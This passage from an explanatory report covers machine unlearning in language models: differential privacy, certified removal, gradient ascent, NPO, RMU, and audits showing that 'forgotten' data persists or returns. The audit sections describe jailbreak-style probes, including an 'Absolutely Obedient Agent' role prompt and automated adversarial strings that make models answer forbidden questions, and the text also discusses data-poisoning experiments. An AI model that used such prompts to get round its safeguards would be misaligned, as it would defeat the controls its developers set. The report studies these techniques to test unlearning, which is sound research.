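The proof also requires every step to use the entire dataset, whereas language models train on small batches. Mu and Klabjan used batches in their own experiments to save computation, and estimated *G* and *L* from samples, so their tests do not quite follow the procedure that the proof covers. The original model also needs noise, which the developer would have to add before release.

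Their largest network was ResNet-18, which they trained to classify the celebrities in the photos as male or female. They measured quality by how often the model correctly ranked a random pair of photos, one from each class. After removal, it did so 94.8% to 95.3% of the time, depending on how far they rewound, against 98.4% for noiseless retraining. On hospital records, with a smaller network, they lost practically no quality. Both results use a fixed amount of noise, chosen to allow comparison with other methods, so they do not show how much quality would be lost at a given ε. Unlike the linear method, this one has no fixed point at which the developer must retrain, but the guarantee weakens with every further deletion if the developer keeps the noise and the number of repeated steps the same.

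### Differential privacy as a guarantee given in advance

Differential privacy limits each record's influence during training, before anyone objects. It uses the same two inequalities, but compares a model trained on all the records with one trained on all but one. At each training step, the developer calculates every record's gradient separately, caps its length, averages the results and adds noise.

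Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained with differential privacy already satisfies the definition of certified removal. When someone objects, the developer could leave the model exactly as it is and still have a certificate, even though the person asked for their data to be removed. Xu and colleagues explain that differential privacy limits the influence of training data but does not carry out a later request for removal. A low ε is still valuable to a person who fears disclosure, because it makes the model very unlikely to have memorised a text that occurs in only one record.

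The guarantee covers only the training stage that used differential privacy. Some developers apply it only to fine-tuning, which does nothing about what the model memorised from web text earlier. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on the language model of the same name, warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

Google pretrained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, entirely with differential privacy on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. To keep the noise that differential privacy adds small relative to the gradients, Google averaged over batches of about 530 million tokens, 33 times the largest that Meta used for Llama 3.

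The report compares the model with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

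Google describes the result as similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so the privacy protection doesn't account for the whole gap. One would expect the especially large loss on TriviaQA, because limiting what a model can learn from any one text also limits how well it learns rare facts.

Google then tested for memorisation with about a million samples from the training data, giving the model 50 tokens of each and checking whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some. This is good evidence that VaultGemma has not memorised text verbatim, but the test does not check whether it learned a fact about someone that many documents state in different words.

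### One person, many records

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people. Google joined short documents together and split long ones to fill each sequence. It also included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. The person's 300 documents would probably span at least 300 sequences.

For a group of *k* records, Koloskova and colleagues give the standard conversion. A guarantee of (ε, δ) for one record becomes (kε, k × e^(kε) × δ) for all of them together. With VaultGemma's values:

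| Sequences with the person's data | ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.00000000011 |
| 3 | 6 | 400 | 0.00000013 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.0009 |
| 11 | 22 | 3.6 billion | above 1 |
| 300 | 600 | about 10²⁶⁰ | above 1 |

δ is an allowance on a probability, so a value above 1 permits anything. The proof therefore guarantees nothing for 11 or more sequences, and even a single document that Google included seven times is only weakly protected. The model might still reveal nothing about a person with 300 documents, but the proof no longer excludes the possibility that it does.

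Certified removal avoids this problem because its guarantee covers the whole forget set from the start. To cover the same set with differential privacy, the developer would have to add much more noise in advance. According to Koloskova and colleagues, the variance of the noise grows at least with the square of the number of records, so protecting 300 records as well as one takes noise at least 300 times as large. In their test with 100 classes of photos, a model trained with differential privacy for the whole forget set never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with a very weak guarantee of ε = 50, while noisy fine-tuning reached 60% with the stronger guarantee of ε = 1.

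A developer could instead make the person the unit of privacy and cap the combined gradient of all that person's documents. This is feasible with user accounts, but with web text it runs into the same obstacle as putting all of one person's documents in one shard.

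## How does approximate unlearning change a trained model?

Nobody can yet certify the removal of data from a language model with 400 billion weights without ruining the model. A developer can instead use approximate unlearning, which usually means briefly fine-tuning the trained model. The methods differ mainly in their objective, the quantity that fine-tuning increases or decreases.

### Training in reverse

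Ordinary training moves every weight against the gradient, which makes the training text more likely. Gradient ascent flips the sign:

new weights = old weights + (small number × gradient at the old weights for the forget set)

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed using approximate unlearning for erasure requests. They tested models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights on passages of 200 tokens. A passage counted as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. The larger models lost little ability, and the largest improved from 62.2% to 70.1% on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

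Later results are much worse, and the one-weight model from the first section helps explain why. Its weight ended at 6 after training on the values 4 and 10, and would have ended at 5 without the 4. Ascent pushes the weight away from 4. If each step is half the weight's current distance from 4, the weight goes from 6 to 7, then to 8.5, then to 10.75. Each step makes the model worse at predicting 4 but also moves the weight further from 5, where it should be, and nothing in the procedure indicates when to stop.

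Real networks can behave the same way. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones. Most unlearning settings either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. Some appeared to work when removing just ten random images, but the researchers could identify those settings only by comparing the results with the retrained models.

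They attribute the failures to the similarity between the forget set and the retain set. A retrained model usually does quite well on examples it has never seen. Their bound gives at most a 0.5% chance that its accuracy on 300 randomly chosen examples differs from its general test accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Pushing accuracy on the forget set far below that level therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. One person's documents are not a random sample, but most of a forum post is ordinary English that a retrained model would predict just as well. *SoK* points out that gradient ascent lowers the probability of a phrase such as "was born in" as well as that of the birth year after it. Some newer methods apply ascent only to the tokens that carry the sensitive content.

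The effect of unlearning also depends on the order in which the model learned its data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same models on four datasets in different orders, then unlearned one of the datasets from each copy in the same way. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the targeted answers by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. For linear regression, they prove that such differences grow exponentially with the number of ascent steps, so the same procedure cannot match retraining for every training history. The proof does not cover methods that use anything beyond gradients from the forget set.

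### Adding text that should stay

A common remedy is to train on some of the retain set at the same time. The fine-tuning then minimises:

loss = −(error on the forget set) + λ × (error on the retain set)

λ sets how much the second part counts. In another version, the second part penalises any difference between the new and the original model's predictions on the retain set. The two parts can pull the same weights in opposite directions, so some methods scale both gradients to the same length before combining them.

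The balanced objective can still fail. In a simplified logistic regression, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that it can move the model away from the retrained one when forget and retain examples are correlated, in which case leaving the model unchanged would approximate retraining better. The retain text is also only a sample. In the running example, its 150,000 tokens are one part in 100 million of the corpus, and the loss directly protects only what that sample covers.

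### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trace the collapse under plain ascent to a gradient that doesn't shrink once the text has become unlikely. The loss has no lower limit either, so the weights keep moving. Their alternative, NPO, adapts a method that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse answer, which here is the text to be forgotten:

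loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here *p* is the probability that the current model gives the text, *p₀* is the probability under the original model, and β (beta) is a setting. The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the ascent gradient for each text multiplied by:

2 × (p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely:

| Probability compared with the original model | Plain ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
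|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one tenth | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| one thousandth | 1 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | practically 0 | 0.02 |

Under negative preference optimization (NPO), texts that the model has already unlearned stop pushing its weights further from the original model. With a very small β, NPO turns into plain gradient ascent. NPO can still damage the model, but more slowly than ascent does. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

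Researchers tested a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. When they removed 1% of the data, plain gradient ascent came closest to a model retrained without that data at the sixth step, then got much worse. When they removed 10%, only negative preference optimization (NPO) with a retain loss, which trains the model to preserve what it learned from the remaining data, kept most of the model's abilities and still passed a statistical comparison with the retrained model. Up to a point, giving the retain loss more weight also improved forgetting, perhaps because the model kept its normal sentence patterns and lost only the specific facts.

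Models often answer in gibberish after gradient ascent, while after NPO with a retain loss they write fluent sentences with the wrong facts. These errors do no harm when they concern invented authors, but a chatbot might name the wrong employer for a real person, and the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate.

### Scrambling the internal representation

As a model reads text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes these instead of the output probabilities. In the form that *SoK* gives, it minimises:

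loss = (distance from the activations on forget text to a fixed random vector)² + α × (distance between new and old activations on retain text)²

α (alpha) sets the weight of the second part. The later layers then receive something close to noise when the forget text appears, and roughly the usual activations otherwise. According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, RMU made a model with 7 billion weights worse at questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks, while its general knowledge stayed largely intact. Those are broad subjects. One person's documents share most of their vocabulary with everybody else's, which probably makes them harder to separate.

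### One calculated step

Influence functions estimate how the weights would have changed if an example had counted slightly less in training. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) sketches the derivation. Removing one of *n* examples means lowering its weight in the average error by 1/n. If the original model sits at a point where the gradient of the average error is zero, then:

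change in weights ≈ H⁻¹ × (sum of the removed examples' gradients) / n

*H* is again the Hessian, so this is essentially the Newton step from certified removal without the noise and the proof. It uses the same forget-set gradient as gradient ascent, but the Hessian adjusts the step in each direction and the factor 1/n limits its size. The update ends after one step, which is meant to approximate the retrained model rather than produce a high error.

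The weak point is the approximation used to avoid inverting the Hessian, which often introduces errors, according to *SIMU* (2025). *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the estimates match actual retraining well for linear models but not for deeper models and larger datasets. The method also assumes that training has reached a point with zero gradient, which is usually not true of a language model that has gone through its corpus only once. According to *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026), researchers have extended influence estimates to language models with up to 52 billion weights, about an eighth of the size in the example, but estimating which documents mattered is easier than removing their effect.

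### Editing selected weights

Task arithmetic first makes the model learn the unwanted text better. The developer trains a copy further on the forget set, works out how its weights changed, and moves the original model the opposite way:

new weights = original weights − λ × (copy's weights − original weights)

This needs no retain set, but λ has to be large enough to have an effect and small enough not to damage other abilities.

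Other methods try to find where the model stores the information. PISCES uses an auxiliary network to split activations into features that people can often interpret, then edits the weights linked to a chosen concept's features. Xu and colleagues' survey reports that PISCES preserved other knowledge better than the methods it was compared with, but removed only slightly more of the target knowledge. It can't remove information in features that nobody has identified, and it doesn't edit the model's attention weights. The model might have recognisable features for a celebrity, but probably not for someone with 300 documents among 30 billion.

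*SoK* also describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions of the model worked just as well as changing the regions that supposedly held the knowledge. If that is generally true, successful forgetting after a local edit is weak evidence that the edited region stored the data.

### Methods that leave the weights alone

Some systems described as unlearning don't change the model. *CURaTE* (2026) stores a numerical summary of each removal request, compares every user question with these summaries, and refuses to answer if the match is close enough. A request can take effect at once and the model loses no abilities, but the information stays in the weights. Other systems add instructions to the prompt or filter the model's output.

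In another variant, the developer trains an assistant model to memorise the forget set, then subtracts the assistant's token scores from the main model's. *Unlearning in LLMs* notes that the operator must keep several models in memory. The method is an odd remedy for an objection, because the developer trains a new model on exactly the documents the person wants out and keeps it running.

Adapters are a borderline case, because anyone who removes the adapter has the old model back. None of these measures protects published weights.

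### Ten dollars, before the difficult part

Suppose the developer makes ten passes over the person's 150,000 tokens and an equal amount of retain text, or 3 million tokens in all. The formula for training costs gives:

6 × 400 billion weights × 3 million tokens ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ operations

At the speed and price assumed earlier, this takes about five chip-hours and costs $10, compared with $50 million for retraining. The model is too large for one chip, but 100 chips would finish in about three minutes. NPO also needs the original model's probabilities for the forget text. Computing them takes one more pass through the 300 documents and costs about 17 cents.

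The $10 doesn't include searching for the documents, choosing settings or testing the result, and staff time probably costs far more than the computing. Trying 50 combinations of step size, retain weight and stopping point would raise the computing cost to $500, and the developer would have to test every candidate for both forgetting and lost abilities. The best settings for one person may not work for the next. Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment to stop ascent varied from case to case without a clear pattern, and Jang and colleagues found that the type of text strongly affected how hard it was to forget.

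### Choosing what goes and what stays

All the methods that change the weights need examples of what to forget, known as a forget set. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that a forget set chosen for convenience can leave out records that contributed to what the model knows. Making a complete list of facts to forget is no easier. *ICCU* (2026) explains that making a model forget even an invented author means removing their birthplace, parents, works and other linked details as well as the name.

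A missed document may matter less in approximate unlearning than in retraining. *SoK* reports that unlearning on a random 5% of the forget set can work about as well as using all of it. For the person in the example, that would be 15 documents. If ascent on a few documents makes the model unlikely to produce the employer's name, it may also reduce what the model reveals from the other documents that mention it. This helps limit disclosure, but it also suggests that the method doesn't undo what each document did to the weights, since it never processes 95% of the documents.

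The same spillover can harm other people. A model that no longer names one person's employer may also give worse answers about colleagues, the company or someone with the same name. Zhang and colleagues saw a related problem in models fine-tuned to refuse, which began to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

A good retain set would include text about these neighbours, but the developer has to guess who they are. *SoK* notes that models lose less when the retain text has the same sentence structure as the forget text. In TOFU, both consist of questions about invented authors, so they match unusually well. TOFU also adds its facts by fine-tuning shortly before the test, whereas a person's web documents entered the model during pretraining, mixed in with everything else. Results from TOFU may therefore not carry over to real cases.

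### Requests that keep arriving

Damage to a model accumulates when unlearning is repeated. *SoK* calculates that if each round reduced a model's abilities by 3%, 20 rounds would reduce them by about 45%. Jang and colleagues had found that models forget a set of passages more easily in successive chunks than all at once, but recent experiments with longer streams of requests show severe damage.

The longest such test comes from Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*. They fine-tuned models on synthetic personal, copyrighted and harmful texts, then processed up to 300 removal requests one after another. Two scores compare the result with a model that never saw the forget set. One covers forgotten texts and the other retained texts, and 1 is a perfect match. After 300 requests, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights had these scores:

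| Method | Match on forgotten texts | Match on retained texts | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| Ascent with retain training | 0.55 | 0.48 | 62.2% | 47.1% |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| NPO with a penalty for changed predictions | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
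| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

MMLU has four options per question, so ascent reduced the model to guessing. Ascent with retain training was erratic, scoring almost zero on both kinds of text after 60 requests and recovering only later.

FIT, the team's method, skips repetitive passages, chooses a gentler or harsher objective for each request, and updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that request. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, it scored 0.89 on forgotten texts and 0.78 on retained texts, but maths accuracy fell from 84.8% to 74.3%. Each request covered only one or two texts, whereas a developer with 10,000 requests a year would receive 300 in 11 days, each covering hundreds of documents.

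In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) tested the removal of knowledge about real people learned in pretraining, which is closer to the running example. They made a Llama model with 3 billion weights forget 20 well-known people in five rounds of four. With plain ascent, the score for other knowledge fell from 0.569 after the first round to 0.004 after the fourth, then recovered to 0.366. With SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model's probabilities, the score fell from 0.724 to 0.620.

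Their remedy records which directions in each layer's inputs the earlier forget sets used, and removes those directions from later updates. With this change, SimNPO ended at 0.720, with similar forgetting. However, each round uses up some of the available directions. At their limit of 256 per round, a layer with 16,384 inputs, the width of Llama 3 405B, could run out after 64 rounds. That would take more than five years if rounds were monthly, or just over two months if they were daily. Belieni and colleagues used a single random seed and say that the method is not sufficient on its own for legal compliance.

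A developer can avoid the build-up by starting again from the original model each month and unlearning the documents of everyone who has objected. If 10,000 requests were spread over the first year, the twelve runs would cost about $650,000, compared with $600 million for monthly retraining. But the developer would have to keep both the original weights and the documents. Unlearning so much text at once may also do more damage than unlearning one person's documents.

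### Influence, knowledge and answers

These methods can have three different outcomes, which research papers often group together as forgetting. For the person's employer, they look like this:

| Outcome | What success means | What the model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing influence | The weights are as they might have been without the 300 documents | Name the employer, if other sources in the corpus do |
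| Removing knowledge | Nobody can get the employer's name from the weights | Use whatever else it learned from the documents |
| Suppressing an answer | The system does not name the employer when users ask | Hold the name in its weights |

Retraining without the documents removes their influence, and influence-based updates approximate that result. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO) only make certain texts less likely. Developers use them hoping to remove knowledge or influence, but a text's low probability does not show that either is gone. *SoK* argues that ascent in practice mostly trains a model to recognise the material it was meant to forget and respond badly to it, which suppresses the material rather than removing it. The evidence for this comes from attempts to recover the information.

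An objection concerns the use of a person's data, so on a strict reading, honouring it means removing that data's influence on the model. On the EDPB's reading, it is enough that nobody can extract the person's data from the model. Under either reading, the model can retain a fact that it also learned from sources the developer may lawfully keep. Merely suppressing the data in the model's outputs is not enough under either reading if the weights still hold memorised data.

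## What do audits find left in a model after unlearning?

After approximate unlearning, a chatbot may stop naming the person's employer, either because the name is gone from the weights or only because the model has stopped giving it in reply to the usual question. Auditors try to determine which has happened. Most audits find that something remains, although some of the best-known tests provide poor evidence.

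### Five ways to test a model

An auditor can start by asking about the person directly, then in other words, in other languages or through related facts. These variations matter because many unlearning methods train the model against particular sentences. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports that a fact can still be inferred from related facts the model retains. A model that no longer names the person's employer might still name their department and their boss, from which a user can infer the employer.

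Automatic scoring can miss information that a model still reveals after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that was asked which language an invented author writes in. Unlearning had cut the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, and the reply's overlap with that answer's wording from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still contained the correct language, "English".

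Membership inference tests for texts instead of facts. A common version for language models averages the model's log probabilities for the least likely tokens in a text. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data. After successful unlearning, the forgotten texts should score like texts that were never in the training data. A test result far below chance is also a bad sign, because an observer can reverse the guess.

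In an extraction test, the auditor tries to make the model write out a training text, for example by supplying its first words. One measure of memorisation compares lengths:

compression ratio = length of the text / length of the shortest prompt that produces it

If a 10-token prompt makes the model write a particular 40-token sentence, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 4. Most of the sentence must then have come from the model rather than the prompt.

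An auditor with access to the weights can also inspect the model's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether a text belongs to the forget set. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) argues for examining these internal representations because small-scale accuracy tests can give a false sense of security.

Finally, the auditor can alter the weights, by training the model a little further or compressing it, and check whether the forgotten material returns.

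All these tests need a baseline, because even a retrained model may still name the employer. A correct answer shows that unlearning failed only if the retrained model would have got it wrong.

### What TOFU and MUSE count as success

TOFU supplies that comparison with questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). To get a reference model, they fine-tune the same starting model on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute.

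A method succeeds on TOFU if it does well on two scores. Model utility measures how well the model performs on what it should still know. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how strongly the unlearned model and the reference model prefer correct answers to wrong ones. A high value means the test found no clear difference between the two models, but it doesn't prove there is none.

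MUSE, short for Machine Unlearning Six-way Evaluation, uses BBC news articles and material related to the Harry Potter books. Three of its criteria test forgetting. The model should not reproduce the texts, answer questions about their content or reveal that they were in its training data. The other three require that the model keep its abilities and that unlearning still work when removals are large or requests are repeated. The forgetting criteria are closer to what an objector wants, since a person may care whether their data was used as well as whether it is disclosed.

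An unlearned model can match a retrained model on the benchmark's questions and still differ from it elsewhere. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* tested unlearned models on related facts that the unlearning had not targeted. Models that passed on the targeted questions differed on these other facts from a model that had never learned them by an average of 2.82 nats, a factor of about 17 in probability. The paper also tested models that kept the facts but had a fixed penalty on the correct answers. In 12 of 45 cases, such a model passed every test that relied on outputs alone.

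### What questions bring out

In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six unlearning methods, using some data from RWKU, a benchmark about 200 real, well-known people whom models know from pretraining. They scored each reply by how much of the reference answer it contained in the same word order. Before unlearning, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 0.79.

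They then asked the same questions in several ways. One prompt told the model to play an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". Another began with answered example questions about the same person. In other tests, software searched for a string that would push the model into answering. The researchers also developed a test that adds noise to the person's name, measures how this changes the activations, and feeds the difference back into the model while it answers. These are the results after the removal of 30 people:

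| Unlearning method | Direct questions | Highest score in any audit | Audit that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.27 | 0.54 | changed activations |
| Training to refuse | 0.46 | 0.81 | "obedient agent" prompt |
| Training towards invented answers | 0.59 | 0.67 | example questions |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.87 | 0.94 | changed activations |

The clearest result is for refusal, where a prompt with no information about anyone restored the model to its original score. The training had therefore only taught it to decline. For gradient ascent, the result depended heavily on the test. The same model scored 0.01 on one test and 0.54 on another, so an auditor who used only the first would have concluded that the removal was complete.

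The scores have weaknesses too. The model scored higher after NPO than before unlearning, and all 12 unlearned versions of a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, scored higher than the original. Unlearning cannot have taught the models more about these people, so the score probably also rewards longer answers or a different style.

The researchers also had few questions, with only 16 for TOFU with 1% removed. On those, gradient ascent lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.50. With 10% removed, NPO lowered the score to 0.13, and no audit raised it above 0.19. Without the score of a model that was never trained on the authors, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining score comes from guessing.

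### What the activations still show

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) make such a comparison in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They train one probe on the original model's activations and one on the unlearned model's, and require the two probes to agree. The probes can then use only information that both models share to predict which texts belong to the forget set. Goel and colleagues call this information residual knowledge and measure it in bits. If half the texts belong to the forget set, one bit means the probes can identify all of them, and zero means they can only guess.

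The table gives their TOFU results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The last column converts the bits into the share of texts that a probe would classify correctly if it made both kinds of error equally often.

| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 | 86% correct |
| Ascent with retain training | 0.62 | 0.32 | 82% |
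| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 | 79% |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 | 72% |
| RMU, which scrambles activations | 0.72 | 0.08 | 66% |
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.002 | 53% |

Retraining leaves almost no trace, so the traces in the other rows come from the forgotten texts rather than the test itself. Output tests can also rank methods wrongly. On a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, NPO had better forget quality than RMU (0.73 against 0.56) but left more than three times as much residual knowledge.

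Residual knowledge shows whether a text was in the forget set, not what the model knows about the text's subject. It may matter more to someone who objects to any use of their data than to someone who fears disclosure. It is still related to the risk of disclosure, however. In the Llama tests, residual knowledge correlated at 0.60 with how well further fine-tuning recovered forgotten material, compared with 0.41 for a standard membership test.

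### Can an auditor tell which data a model has unlearned?

Earlier sections described certified removal, which limits by a number ε how well anyone can distinguish an unlearned model from one that never used the data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues test this limit from the other side:

1. The auditor sets aside some batches of training data and picks half of them at random.
2. The developer's software trains a model on the chosen half together with the retain set, and then unlearns the chosen half.
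3. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches it had trained on.
4. After repeating this many times, the auditor calculates the smallest ε that would be consistent with so many correct guesses.

After exact unlearning, the chosen and unchosen batches would look alike, so the guesses would be no better than chance. The researchers ran the test on small photos in 100 classes and on text by Shakespeare. For noisy fine-tuning and partial rewinding, two methods with proofs, the smallest ε consistent with the results was very low. This gives no reason to doubt the certificates, though it doesn't prove them correct. For gradient ascent, a Hessian-based method and ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, ε often had to be above 50. A limit that high would be worthless, because it would allow an outcome to be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely after unlearning as after clean training.

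The auditor in these tests knew the model's initial weights and the order of the training data, which an outsider would not know. The results therefore show that the unlearned data still influences the model, but they don't show that a chatbot's users could discover this.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, tested ten methods on six datasets with an audit that doesn't need a retrained model for comparison. Retraining passed the audit. Methods that raise the error on the forget set, such as gradient ascent, failed and made the models worse. Hessian-based methods failed even when they had a formal certificate. A valid certificate rules out such a failure if the audit measures the same property, so the assumptions behind the proofs, such as a bowl-shaped loss, presumably did not hold for these models.

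The two audits disagree about fine-tuning on the retain set, which passed in Ye and colleagues' tests. Figures in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) suggest that fine-tuning may remove enough of the data's influence to pass a lenient test but not a strict one. When researchers removed 1% of the data, a membership test scored 76 out of 100 on the original model and 50, or chance, after retraining. Fine-tuning lowered the score to 60, a bit more than 60% of the way to chance, while a form of gradient ascent lowered it only to 74. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on new examples from 75.5% to 66.7%.

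In the Hubble experiments, texts seen early in training faded as training continued. This suggests that long training on other text might also protect a person against disclosure without removing the influence of their documents.

### Planted data that unlearning does not remove

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested for influence by planting it. They added faint random noise to 1.5% of the training examples and kept a record of the noise. They then trained a model, told an unlearning method to remove exactly those examples, and calculated a score for each one:

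score = (gradient at the clean example · planted noise) / (noise level × length of the gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The gradient here shows how the model's error changes with the input. If the noise left no trace, it is unrelated to the gradient and the scores average zero. This test needed only one training run, while the strongest membership tests require hundreds of extra models.

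Researchers tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier, ResNet-18, and most of them also on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights. Each method could use up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. Most did well on a standard membership test, but none fully removed the effect of noise planted in the training data.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also planted data that damaged the model in other ways, and the outcome depended on the kind of damage. With 1,250 harmful images among 50,000, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% after retraining. This further training usually failed when the planted images made the model misclassify one specific target. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. *MUBox* (2025) also reports that removing planted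 data works much better for some attacks than for others.

These results probably overstate the problem for an ordinary forum post, because in simplified tests the harmful examples moved the weights further than random clean examples did, and in directions that training on clean data hardly corrects. The experiments are better evidence about audits, since they show that a model can pass a standard membership test while the removed data still affects it.

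### Material that comes back

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, trained unlearned models a little further to see what would return. Their main model, Yi-6B, has 6 billion weights, and the forget sets contained scientific abstracts and computer code. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent for 100 requests in a row and then fine-tuned the model briefly on everything it was supposed to have forgotten:

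| Size of the unlearning steps | Forget set: after unlearning → after further training | Retain set: after unlearning → after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |

The recovery on the forget set by itself is weak evidence that anything remained, because the researchers had just trained the model on those texts again. A stronger test would give the same training to a model that had never seen the texts and compare the two. The retain column provides better evidence, because accuracy on the retain texts returned almost exactly to its old level even though the further training included none of them. The unlearning had evidently made those abilities inaccessible without destroying them, and it probably did the same to much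 of the forgotten material. Only the largest steps caused permanent loss, and they ruined the model.

Training on a tenth of the forget set was also enough to restore performance. In the example, someone with 30 of the person's 300 documents might therefore restore what the model had learned from the other 270. Training on unrelated text did much less. In the most successful case, a method that changes only selected weights lowered accuracy on the forget set to 27.8%, and further training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. However, the method also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 14 points, which is a large loss.

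The experiments also expose a fault in membership tests. After the largest steps and the further training, the model could predict almost nothing, but its membership score was 74.5, higher than the original model's 70.8. The test measures whether the model gives forget and retain texts different probabilities, which even a broken model can do.

Researchers found in 2024 that compressing a model could bring back knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed, and Chen and colleagues list compression among the known routes to recovery. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Compression rounds both values to 0.3, which erases the change. This applies mainly to light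 unlearning. Xu and colleagues report that compression did not restore models whose performance had collapsed, although further training often did. A developer that releases a compressed version should audit that version.

### Tests that supply what they claim to find

The unlearning method RMU reduced a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, but training on just five examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite this experiment in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* and explain why such results are hard to interpret.

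They first show that some of TOFU's answers can be guessed without knowing the facts. They trained Phi-1.5, a model older than the benchmark, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. It then did significantly better on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered, so it must have learned regularities in how the benchmark's correct answers differ from the wrong ones. If a model improves on forgotten authors after training on retained ones, the improvement may therefore be new learning.

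A prompt can also carry information. In one well-known attack, software searches for 100 tokens that make a model answer forbidden questions. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold:

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

Each answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so 55% of 1,300 answers take about 1,430 bits. In principle, the prompt could hold all the answers that the attack drew out. To support this, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the answers, used the trained model to find an attack prompt, and gave that prompt to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A prompt can therefore raise scores on a model that has not undergone unlearning, but some of the gain may come from knowledge that the original model already had and used poorly.

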